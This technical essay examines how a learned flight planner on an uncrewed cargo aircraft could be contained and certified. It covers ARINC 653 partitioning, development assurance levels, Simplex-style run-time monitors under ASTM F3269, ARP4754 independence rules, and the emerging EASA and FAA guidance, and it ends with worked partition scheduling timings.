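# Containing a learned flight planner with ARINC 653 partitioning and a small certified monitor

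## The aircraft computer, the learned planner and the two kinds of containment

ARINC 653 is a standard for the operating systems of aircraft computers that run several programs. Each program or group of programs runs in a partition, which has its own protected memory and fixed slots of processor time. Partitioning is meant to keep a fault in an unimportant program from affecting an important one. Airliners have carried computers of this general kind since the 1990s.

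Engineers would now like aircraft computers to run a flight planner trained on data or by trial and error. The planner proposes the path the aircraft should fly, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. A partition does not check whether that path is safe. The usual remedy is to add a small monitor, certified separately from the planner, that hands control to a simple backup controller when the planner goes wrong. To judge whether the partition and the monitor are enough together, we first need to know why aircraft computers have partitions.

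### From one box per function to a shared computer

For decades, each job on an aircraft had its own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, describes this "federated" design. The autopilot, autothrottle, flight management and displays each ran on separate hardware and exchanged little beyond sensor and control data, so a fault in one mostly stayed there. But a large airliner could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions, all needing space, power, cooling and maintenance, and one faulty processor could prevent takeoff.

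Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) lets many functions share common computers. The Boeing 777 had an early version, built by Honeywell. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) describes its operating system as a precursor of the interface that ARINC 653 defined in 1997. In *Boeing 787 Integrations Next Step* (Aviation Today, 2005), the 787's chief systems engineer, Mike Sinnett, said that a central system running an ARINC 653 operating system had eliminated more than 100 separate boxes. The system was to host up to 80 functions, and Boeing promised an avionics suite 2,000 pounds lighter than earlier ones. The Airbus A380 instead spreads shared computers across a network, with no central machine, according to *Integrated Modular Avionics Less Is More* (Aviation Today, 2007).

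Sharing a computer removes the natural barrier between functions. A faulty program can monopolise the processor, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to another program's actuators. The affected program can do very little about it, since the damage is to the machine it runs on. Rushby gives the example of the Phobos 1 spacecraft, which was lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

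His benchmark for a good partitioning scheme is the old federated design. The scheme should contain faults as well as if every partition had its own processor and dedicated lines carried the messages between them. This sets one requirement about space (no partition may change another's code or private data, or command its devices) and one about time (no partition may affect the service another gets from a shared resource).

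Partitioning has two limits. First, it addresses only the hazard that sharing adds, so if the processor fails, every partition on it fails too. Krodel and Romanski worry about this where two functions could substitute for each other in an emergency, such as air traffic control communications and flight management. If both run on one computer, a single failure can remove both. Second, partitions send each other data on purpose, and partitioning lets those data through.

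Partitioning can also save a lot of money, because developers need to build each program only to the standard that its own failures call for. Without partitions, a bug in a trivial program could bring down a vital one, so every program on the computer would have to meet the standard of the most critical. Partitioning therefore appeals to anyone with a learned planner, which could hardly meet the highest standard.

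### How aviation grades failures

"Critical" has a fairly exact meaning here. The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effect and gives each class a tolerable frequency. A second scale, the development assurance level (DAL), sets how rigorously engineers must develop each function or item.

| Failure class | Effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
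|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |

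Failures with no effect on safety have no probability target and correspond to level E. This pairing of levels with failure classes is standard across the industry. Rushby gives it for level A software, and Hardware AI Review's *What Is Design Assurance Level (DAL) in Aerospace?* gives it for levels C and D.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Meeting that limit is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

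Unlike the probabilities, a DAL describes how something was developed, and only indirectly how often it will fail. Hardware wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a design mistake in software is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Developers of simple systems can look for such mistakes with exhaustive tests. For complex systems, as the FAA acknowledges, exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, and applicants may instead rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them, and verifying that the design meets them. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the process must be.

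These definitions assume people on board. On an uncrewed cargo aircraft, the potential victims are on the ground or in other aircraft. The authorities may use different rules and numbers for such aircraft, but the principle of grading by worst effect still applies.

### What the planner does, and what training leaves out

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is flying at 60 m/s (216 km/h) with a boundary ahead that it must not cross. The boundary is a vertical surface drawn on the map, with a line of hills behind it. Three layers of software get the aircraft to its destination.

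Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of a ridge and another aircraft. The planner uses that description, together with the aircraft's position and destination, to propose a path, which can be pictured as a series of points in space, each with a time. The inner flight-control loop then moves the control surfaces and the throttle many times a second to keep the aircraft on the path. In this example, only the planner is learned. It proposes a new path every second, during which the aircraft travels 60 m.

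Errors are easier to catch in some layers than in others. Detecting a perception error requires another source of information about the same part of the world, and an error in the inner loop can upset the aircraft almost at once. The planner's errors are easier to catch because its output is a geometric path that a short program can compare with a stored map, and it usually takes some seconds for a bad path to lead the aircraft to a bad position. If a learned component has to go somewhere in the chain, the planner is arguably the best place for it, provided that the map and the aircraft's estimated position are right.

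There is also precedent for a less trusted program sending commands to a more trusted one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a flight guidance system so complex that its makers could certify it only to level C. It still sends steering commands to a level A autopilot, and the flight control system as a whole has to meet level A.

The planner is new in that its behaviour comes from training instead of rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers, until the paths it produces score well on recorded examples or in simulated flights. The normal way of thinking about failure doesn't work for such a planner. The FAA defines a failure mode as a specific way in which an item may fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak, and an engineer can list these three modes and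 work out what follows from each.

Conventional software has no such physical modes, so engineers instead trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that exercise those lines. Code that traces to no requirement is a warning sign. Engineers can't trace a trained network this way, because no particular weight implements a requirement such as "stay 300 m from terrain". The program that runs the network is short, ordinary code that only multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions. A handful of test inputs will execute every line of it, but engineers who reach that full coverage still know almost nothing about the flight paths the network will produce.

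ASTM International's standard for drones that contain such functions is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Its 2017 edition listed requirements, traceability, test cases and the removal of unintended functionality among the obstacles to certifying them conventionally. Better models have not removed these obstacles. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) raise much the same problem for the large pretrained models that now do perception and planning in drones and cars. They write that software engineering assumes explicit specifications and traceable execution, and that these models provide neither.

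Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the planner's possible inputs. If the planner receives the terrain as a grid of 50 by 50 heights, each rounded to one of 20 values, there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible terrains, even before counting differences in wind, traffic or fuel. A good path through one valley also does not guarantee a good path through a slightly different one.

The sample also has to support a very low rate of bad paths. The planner makes 3,600 proposals per hour of flight, so if every bad path ended in a fatal crash, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow about three bad paths in ten trillion proposals. A single bad path is less dangerous than that, because a new proposal replaces it after 60 m. But the planner's inputs will hardly have changed over that distance, so it may well keep making the same mistake until the aircraft reaches the hill.

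Therefore, neither of the regulator's normal methods works for the planner. It has too many possible inputs to test them all. Development assurance was meant for such cases, but it depends on the tracing that training eliminates.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

One option is to design the system so that the planner's failures matter less, instead of trying to predict how it will fail. In *ASTM F3269*, their account of the standard's revision, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this idea to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on the Simplex architecture. They also cite a 2001 paper in which Lui Sha, a University of Illinois computer scientist whose slogan was "using simplicity to control complexity", used the architecture in an aerospace setting.

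Sha explains the idea with a system that must sort lists correctly and, preferably, fast. The engineers have a slow program, bubble sort, that they can prove correct, and a fast program that they can't. They put the two in separate virtual machines. A small verified go-between lets the fast program rearrange the items on the list but not change, add or delete any. When the fast program finishes, the go-between checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or doesn't arrive before a timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The system therefore always returns a correctly sorted list, however the fast program works.

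Flying is harder to check than sorting, because there is no quick test of whether a path is the right one. Sha instead checks whether a command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can still handle. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts it without proof that it is right. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

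Answering the easier question also guarantees less. A planner that wastes fuel or wanders will pass the test every time, as long as the backup could still rescue the aircraft. Simplex guarantees safety and a minimum level of performance, and anything better depends on the complex controller.

F3269-21 turns the pattern into a set of named parts under the heading of run-time assurance, which means keeping a system safe while it operates, as opposed to proving beforehand that every part of it is correct. In the cargo aircraft the parts would look like this:

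| Part | Name in F3269-21 | Job in the cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | Complex Function | The learned planner, proposing a path every second |
| Input checker | Input Manager | Checks position, speed and other data for consistency before the trusted parts use them |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Decides whether the planner may stay in charge |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Passes on one source of commands, either the planner's or the backup's |
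| Backup controller | Recovery Function | Turns the aircraft away from the boundary and keeps it safe |

Everything in the table except the planner has to be "assured", meaning there must be enough evidence that it was developed rigorously. The standard also defines Predefined Bounds, the limits within which the aircraft counts as safe. The boundary on the map is one of these bounds, and crossing it would be a failure of the whole arrangement, whichever part caused it. The monitor uses a stricter threshold derived from the bounds, because an aircraft flying at 60 m/s needs room to turn. The size of the margin is calculated from the turning distance, delays and sensor error.

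Nagarajan and colleagues say the monitor can either examine the planner's output directly or ignore the planner and watch what the aircraft does. They also require that, at every point where the planner is to operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe starting from that point. If either is missing, the designer has to supply it or prevent the planner from operating there.

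None of this depends on what is inside the planner. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can change the primary controller, here the planner, without repeating the verification of the safety mechanism, and that this verification gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex. This is useful for a planner that its developers may want to retrain every few months. They add that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. An aircraft whose backup takes over every few minutes may be safe, but it will deliver little cargo. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treated repeated takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

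### Isolation and output bounding

Sha's sorting system contains its untrusted program in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is isolation, which prevents one program from corrupting or delaying another. The virtual machines stop the fast program from damaging the slow one, and the timer stops it from holding up the answer. The second is the go-between's check that the list is in order, which keeps a bad answer from doing harm. The equivalent for an aircraft is output bounding, which prevents a program's commands from leading the aircraft into danger, whatever the program computes.

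Suppose the planner in the cargo aircraft sends a path that crosses the boundary and runs into a hillside 3 km ahead, 50 seconds away. It can do this without any software fault. The planner never crashes, finishes within its time slot every second, and never touches memory outside its partition. The path has the right length and format, and every coordinate is a legal number.

Even flawless partitioning cannot prevent this, because the planner has broken no rule that a partition enforces. Its path travels over a channel that the designers provided for this purpose. When Rushby tried to restate his benchmark as a requirement that software in one partition be "unaffected" by software in the others, he conceded that the wording needed a qualification to allow intended communications. The old federated design would not have helped any more than IMA does, because a planner in its own box, with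 its own processor and power supply, could send the same path down a dedicated wire.

Something very like the hillside case has happened with a human pilot in place of the planner. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had fitted less than two years before, detected the coming collision without needing to identify the cause of the dive. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

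Output bounding also has a weakness, because in an IMA aircraft the monitor may well share a computer with the planner it checks. If a stray write from the planner could alter the monitor's stored map, the monitor might approve a path into a hill. If the planner could hold the processor for a few seconds too long, the monitor's result would arrive too late for the aircraft to turn away. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it does its job correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. A partitioned operating system can supply the first two properties. The third depends on the monitor and the backup controller themselves, and on whether the assumed faults include the ones that occur.

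## Deciding how critical the planner may be and which rules apply

### A hazard assessment for the cargo aircraft

Developers have to decide how rigorously to build each part of an aircraft before they design most of those parts. They start with a functional hazard assessment, a worksheet that lists each function, the ways it could fail and how bad the result would be. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) did this assessment for a neural network that helps to steer an aircraft along a runway. For every function, they considered what would happen if it stopped, and what would happen if it kept running but produced wrong results that nobody noticed. They also assessed each phase of flight separately, because the same fault can be much worse in one phase than in another.

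The procedure carries over to the cargo aircraft, whose planner has the function of supplying a flight path. Suppose for now that there is no monitor, and that the authority treats a crash that could kill people on the ground as catastrophic. The worksheet might then contain these rows:

| Failure of the planner | Where | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no new path, and the system notices | Anywhere | A simpler function must take over before the last path runs out | Major |
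| Sends a wrong path, and nothing notices | High over open country | A longer flight that burns more fuel | Minor |
| Sends a wrong path, and nothing notices | Low, near the boundary and the hills | The aircraft crosses the boundary or hits a hill | Catastrophic |

The worst row determines the level, so the function of supplying a path needs level A. A planner that performed this function alone would also need level A, and no accepted method exists for developing a neural network to that level. The developers can lower the planner's level only by changing the design so that a wrong path alone cannot cause a crash.

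### How much a monitor lowers the planner's level

The guideline for assigning levels is ARP4754, published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The current edition is ARP4754B. The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, introduced the rule the industry still uses for failures that happen only when several parts go wrong together. The guideline calls such a group of parts a functional failure set and each part a member.

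If a catastrophic failure needs only one member to go wrong, that member must be at level A. If it needs several independent members to go wrong, the developers can develop either one member to level A or two to level B. Any other members get the level that their own errors would call for if everything else worked, but never lower than C. However finely the developers split the system, every set of members that leads to a catastrophe must still contain one at A or two at B.

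With a monitor in place, a wrong path leads to a crash only if something else fails as well. The monitor may miss the bad path, the switch may not act on the monitor's decision, or the backup controller may fly badly once it has control. This gives three failure sets, each made up of the planner and one other part. Applying the rule to all three gives the following minimum levels:

| Part | With one member at A | With two members at B |
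|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | C | B |
| Monitor | A | B |
| Switch | A | B, or A if it could cause a crash by itself |
| Backup controller | A | B, or A if it could cause a crash by itself |

Only the left-hand column is currently workable, with the planner at level C and everything that guards against it at level A. The right-hand column looks cheaper because it avoids level A almost everywhere, but it needs a planner at level B, and neither the draft standard for learned components nor Europe's regulator currently covers that level.

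A monitor therefore lowers the planner's required assurance level by two, but even a good monitor does not allow an entirely unassured planner to fly. If the monitor and the backup work, a planner error causes only a takeover, which might be a minor event and so require no more than level D. The planner must still meet at least level C. This is a sensible precaution because a poor planner would need the monitor to catch errors far more often, and the monitor could miss one each time.

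DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, seems more lenient than ARP4754 about monitored functions. It allows a monitored function's software to have the level that matches the loss of that function, provided the monitor has the level of the worst failure it guards against. The monitor's developers must also show that it detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions, and that the fault causing the hazard can't also disable the monitor. This might suggest level D for a planner whose loss is a minor event, but software levels depend on the assessment of the whole system, so the floor in ARP4754 would normally apply.

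### What "independent" demands

All of this credit depends on the members being independent, and ARP4754 distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the functions are different enough that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to cause errors in both. Item development independence means the hardware and software that implement them are different enough that one design mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

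The planner and the monitor differ in both function and design. The planner proposes paths and the monitor compares them with limits, and a trained network has little in common with a short conventional program. The developers could easily lose the independence this gives them. If they trained the planner in a simulator built from the monitor's terrain map, and the map was missing a ridge, the planner would learn to fly through the ridge and the monitor would approve the path. Similarly, if both parts use the same estimate of the aircraft's position, a 500 m error in it can make both wrong. In ARP4754 terms, the map and the position estimate can each become a failure set with a single member, which needs level A or an independent second source.

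If two functions are independent but the items that implement them are not, those items lose the reduction in assurance level and return to the level required by the worst failure. In an IMA aircraft, the level C planner and the level A monitor may run on the same processor under the same operating system, where a single fault could release a bad path and stop the monitor at the same time. The partitioning software must therefore be at level A, even though the planner is only at level C.

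### A draft standard that stops at level C

Level C would still be hard for a learned planner to meet, because DO-178C relies on tracing requirements into the software at that level too. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing a standard to fill the gap, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee described its seventh draft to the FAA in a presentation (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

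The first issue of the standard was to cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only machine-learning components that were trained by supervised learning and did not keep learning in service. Developers would still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they could not use the standard at all if the component needed a level above C.

A supervised planner in the cargo aircraft might just fit within the standard. Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer, and for a planner these could be recorded flights or paths that a slow conventional planner computed on the ground. The planner's level would be C, the highest the standard allows for supervised learning. If the authority rejected the claim that the planner and the monitor are independent, the planner's level would rise to A and the standard would no longer apply.

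*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains what developers would have to do instead of tracing. They would first state the conditions in which the network has to work. They would then collect data that represent those conditions, separate the training data from the test data, and show that the trained network meets its requirements on examples that were not used in training. Finally, they would convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as it did after training. This process is usually called learning assurance, and it moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data.

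This helps to explain why a planner trained by reinforcement learning doesn't fit. The planner tries paths in a simulator and gets a score for each flight, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. An assessor has no fixed set of correct answers to inspect. The planner's own choices determine which situations it sees, and a mistake in the scoring rule can teach it to do the wrong thing consistently. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue.

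To stay within scope, developers might train one planner by reinforcement learning, record the paths it chooses, and then train a second planner on those paths by supervised learning. The second planner would nominally be within scope, but its training labels would come from an unassured network. It is hard to see how the developers could show that those labels were correct without checking them by some other method.

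The standard has also been delayed. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target date of December 31, 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027, so usable guidance for a planner trained that way will take longer.

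Even after the standard is published, regulators will still have to accept it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is uneasy that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives less guidance on how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then have to show that the network installed on the aircraft meets those requirements.

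### Europe: new guidance for aircraft without a pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has chosen to write general guidance before approving many applications. It sorts AI systems by the role of the human. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting people and Level 2 systems as working with them, while a person oversees any automatic decisions. Level 3 systems may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. These levels are unrelated to DALs. The cargo aircraft belongs in Level 3 because nobody can sensibly review a new path every second.

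EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Its detailed specifications cover only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

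For a learned planner, the more relevant document is Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, which came out on June 3, 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by August 12. A concept paper isn't a regulation, but EASA noted in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying the earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design that existing rules don't adequately cover.

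The new issue also seems to allow for something like a monitor. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, which is hard to provide when no human is present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, EASA proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human overseer. If EASA keeps the idea, a monitor might help an applicant meet the Act's oversight requirement.

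That would be a different kind of credit from a lower assurance level, and EASA has been strict about assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only learned components that are trained by offline supervised learning and contain no items at level A or B. It also does not allow a lower level simply because the learned component is part of a larger system.

That last restriction can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the developers may use ARP4754 to give the planner level C, but must then develop the whole planner to C, without assigning any part a lower level. On the broad reading, they may not use the surrounding architecture to lower the planner's level at all. The planner would then keep the level A of its function, and EASA would refuse it however good the monitor was. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants must apply the full rigour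 of the component's "assigned level", which fits the narrow reading, but they also reject "assuming a lower criticality within a higher-level system", which sounds more like the broad one. An applicant would have to settle this with EASA first, because the whole case for the planner depends on it.

According to the blog post, an EASA board could also reduce the required level by one if an applicant can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall. But the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would be of little use for a planner that can fly the aircraft into terrain.

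### The United States: one project at a time

The FAA first agrees on methods with individual applicants and hopes to generalise from them later. Its main statement of this policy is the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI but acknowledges that the supporting software and hardware guidance is not. It treats learning AI as a research topic.

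If developers freeze a planner before each flight, it counts as learned, even if they retrain it every few months. The FAA still expects every new version to go through safety assurance, which removes some of the benefit of a monitor that doesn't depend on the planner's internals. The developers can reuse the monitor and its evidence unchanged, but at level C they have to produce new evidence for each retrained planner.

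The roadmap advises the industry to gain experience first where failures do little harm, such as on small uncrewed aircraft. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on these aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control, which is three levels below what an airliner would need for the same failure. The required level therefore depends as much on the cargo aircraft's size and where it flies as on its software. A light drone over farmland might need no more than level D for any of its parts, but an aircraft weighing several tonnes and flying at 60 m/s near a town would very likely need a higher level.

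On monitors, the roadmap promises no credit. It lists run-time assurance among its research topics, with three questions for anyone who proposes it:

1. Did the developers design the evaluation model correctly?
2. If the secondary system can guarantee safe performance, why is it only the backup?
3. How confident can anyone be that the secondary system really provides that guarantee?

On the second question, the backup controller can keep the cargo aircraft safe but can't find a good route to the destination. The other two questions are harder, and choosing assurance levels can't answer them. Their answers depend on how the monitor assesses the aircraft's situation and whether the backup can keep the aircraft safe from every state in which it might take over.

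The FAA planned to finish a study of run-time monitoring by the end of 2025, and it thought the world's authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report for the FAA published in June 2026, doesn't suggest that the problem has been solved. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024 and includes run-time assurance among the ways to reduce risk, but its recommendations still call for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

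ASTM's F3269 is a voluntary standard, so following it does not by itself satisfy a regulation. An applicant can offer it as a means of compliance, and the authority decides whether to accept it for that aircraft. The FAA's roadmap lists several standards from SAE and RTCA, the body behind DO-178C, that the agency wants to apply or extend to AI, but F3269 isn't among them. F3269's named parts are still useful for organising a design. The required level for each part has to come from a hazard assessment, and the applicant has to persuade the authority that the arrangement justifies a lower level for the planner.

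### Arguing for a learned component at level A

Some researchers are trying to replace the process-based standards with a direct argument about the finished product. The FAA and NASA are exploring a framework called the Overarching Properties, under which a product is fit for approval if its makers can show that it has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that is wanted.
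- **Correctness:** the product does what they defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is the difficult property for a neural network, because engineers can't trace its weights to requirements and so can't identify the parts that serve no requirement. In its roadmap, the FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

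In a study for the FAA, Paul and colleagues at GE tested the framework on a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft after it touches down. Three cameras photograph the runway, and a small neural network for each camera estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic.

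The network is tiny by current standards. It takes a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels and has four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator, all showing one runway. Even so, its error on night images was four to six times as large as on morning, afternoon or overcast images.

Paul and colleagues require the developers to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable result and to address each one with a requirement, rather than trying to show that every part of the network is harmless. They also count ordinary inaccuracy as a failure. Networks can be expected to give wrong answers for some normal but unfamiliar images, but such an error may still make the aircraft leave the runway.

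No requirement on the network can reliably catch that kind of error, because the network has only its training to recognise it with. Paul and colleagues therefore allow the requirement to apply to a downstream component. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

This is the clearest place in any of these frameworks for a run-time monitor. In the cargo aircraft, the downstream requirement would be that the switch hands control to the backup whenever the monitor rejects a path. The innocuity argument would then hold even if the planner were occasionally wrong, as long as the monitor and the backup worked.

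The runway example is weaker than that. If the developers trained all three networks on similar images, darkness might mislead them in the same direction, and the comparison would find nothing wrong. Two networks that agreed on a wrong answer wouldn't set off the alarm either. An announcement also can't steer the aircraft, so with no pilot on board something else would have to take over. Paul and colleagues present the three networks as a simple illustration and say other methods are possible. A monitor that checks a path against a stored map has an advantage because it doesn't need a second learned component to find the first one's mistakes.

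Even for the cargo aircraft, the argument works only if the developers have identified every relevant failure, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. A monitor eases the problem because it can reject a path into a hill even if nobody foresaw why the planner would propose it. But the developers must have identified hills as a danger. The argument still fails if the monitor's limits don't cover a danger, such as a crane put up last week.

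The study also falls far short of an approval. It covers only supervised learning, does not represent FAA policy, and leaves open how to quantify a network's probability of failure.

### What the authorities have approved so far

The most advanced American case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a function from Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function. It described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results to the FAA, and the two then agreed on how to show compliance. Although the network was only one component of a larger product, the FAA did not relax its requirements.

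In Europe, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would allow a first system for assisting a human operator to be certified in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

The collision avoidance system ACAS X comes closer to planning a path, since it tells pilots to climb or descend. Its designers compute the best advice in advance with a model of how aircraft move and store the results in tables, though the FAA's roadmap lists it as an existing use of machine learning. It also handles only one narrow task, and on an airliner the crew normally does the flying.

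Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor EASA's conference paper of September 2026 mentions an approved learned planner that flies an aircraft without a pilot's decision. The developers of the cargo aircraft would have to negotiate their own terms with the authority. Their best case would be a supervised planner at level C, with a monitor, switch and backup controller at level A. They would also need to show that the planner can't interfere with the monitor, which runs on the same computer.

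## Isolating the planner's software with ARINC 653

An ARINC 653 operating system isolates the planner from the safety monitor with protected memory, a fixed schedule, controlled message channels and a health monitor. The health monitor is the part of the operating system that responds to software and hardware faults. It is separate from the safety monitor, which checks the planner's paths.

These mechanisms all serve Rushby's criterion that each partition should behave as if it had its own computer. Engineers can't test this directly because the separate computers don't exist, but they can test Rushby's other version, that software in one partition is unaffected by the other partitions. On a computer that meets this requirement, the monitor's developers can test their program while the planner's partition is empty or holds a dummy that sends sample paths, and their results will still be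 valid once the real planner is in place.

### Memory protection

The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in the processor's supervisor mode and can execute any instruction. The partitions run in user mode, where the hardware blocks dangerous instructions, such as those that halt the processor or change the memory settings.

A circuit called the memory management unit (MMU) checks every address that a program in user mode tries to read or write against tables that list the running partition's memory regions. If the planner tries to write outside those regions, the MMU blocks the write and the kernel takes over. Most processors control devices through memory addresses, so the same tables can keep the planner from commanding the control surfaces directly.

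The tables can make some regions read-only. A learned planner's weights don't change in flight, so they can be kept in a read-only region, where a bug in the planner's own code can't alter them. In *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, Krodel (2004) argues that the tables themselves should not change once the programs have started. He also wants them checked for errors, such as overlapping regions, by a separate tool that shares no code with the software that built them.

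### The timetable

Memory protection can't stop the planner from using the processor for too long, so the kernel also divides processor time among the partitions. It follows a timetable called the major frame, which repeats for as long as the computer runs. As Lukić, Friedrich and Durak (2025) explain in *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics Configurations*, three numbers determine when a partition runs: the length of its time window, how often the window recurs, and how far into the frame it first opens.

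Suppose the cargo aircraft has a major frame of 100 ms, made of two identical halves:

| Partition | First window opens at | Length | Recurs every | Share of processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0 ms | 10 ms | 50 ms | 20% |
| Monitor | 10 ms | 5 ms | 50 ms | 10% |
| Flight control, including the switch and the backup controller | 15 ms | 15 ms | 50 ms | 30% |
| Planner | 30 ms | 20 ms | 50 ms | 40% |

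At the start of each window, the kernel sets a timer. When the time is up, the timer interrupts the running program and the kernel starts the next partition. Only the kernel can set the clock, because a partition able to adjust it could take time from the others, as Krodel points out.

Engineers can use the timetable to calculate the longest time the computer can take to respond to a change. Navigation reads the sensors at 0 ms. If a gust pushes the aircraft off course just afterwards, navigation doesn't detect the change until it reads the sensors again at 50 ms. The monitor finishes its check by 65 ms, and flight control has acted by 80 ms. The longest computing delay is therefore 80 ms, during which the aircraft flies 4.8 m. Sensors and actuators add further delays.

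The worst delay depends on the order of the windows. If the planner ran straight after navigation, flight control would finish 20 ms later in each half, and the worst delay would be 100 ms. Shorter windows would reduce the delay, but the kernel would spend more time switching between partitions. The timetable above ignores switching time. If each switch took 0.1 ms, the eight switches in the frame would use 0.8% of the processor. With windows a tenth as long, switching would use 8%.

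The planner's 40% share gives it 400 ms of processor time per second, split into 20 windows. A path that needs 350 ms of processor time would fit, but computing it would take 18 windows and finish 860 ms after it began. By then the aircraft would be about 50 m past the position from which the planner started. The 80 ms delay applies to the monitor and flight control, which don't have to wait for a new path.

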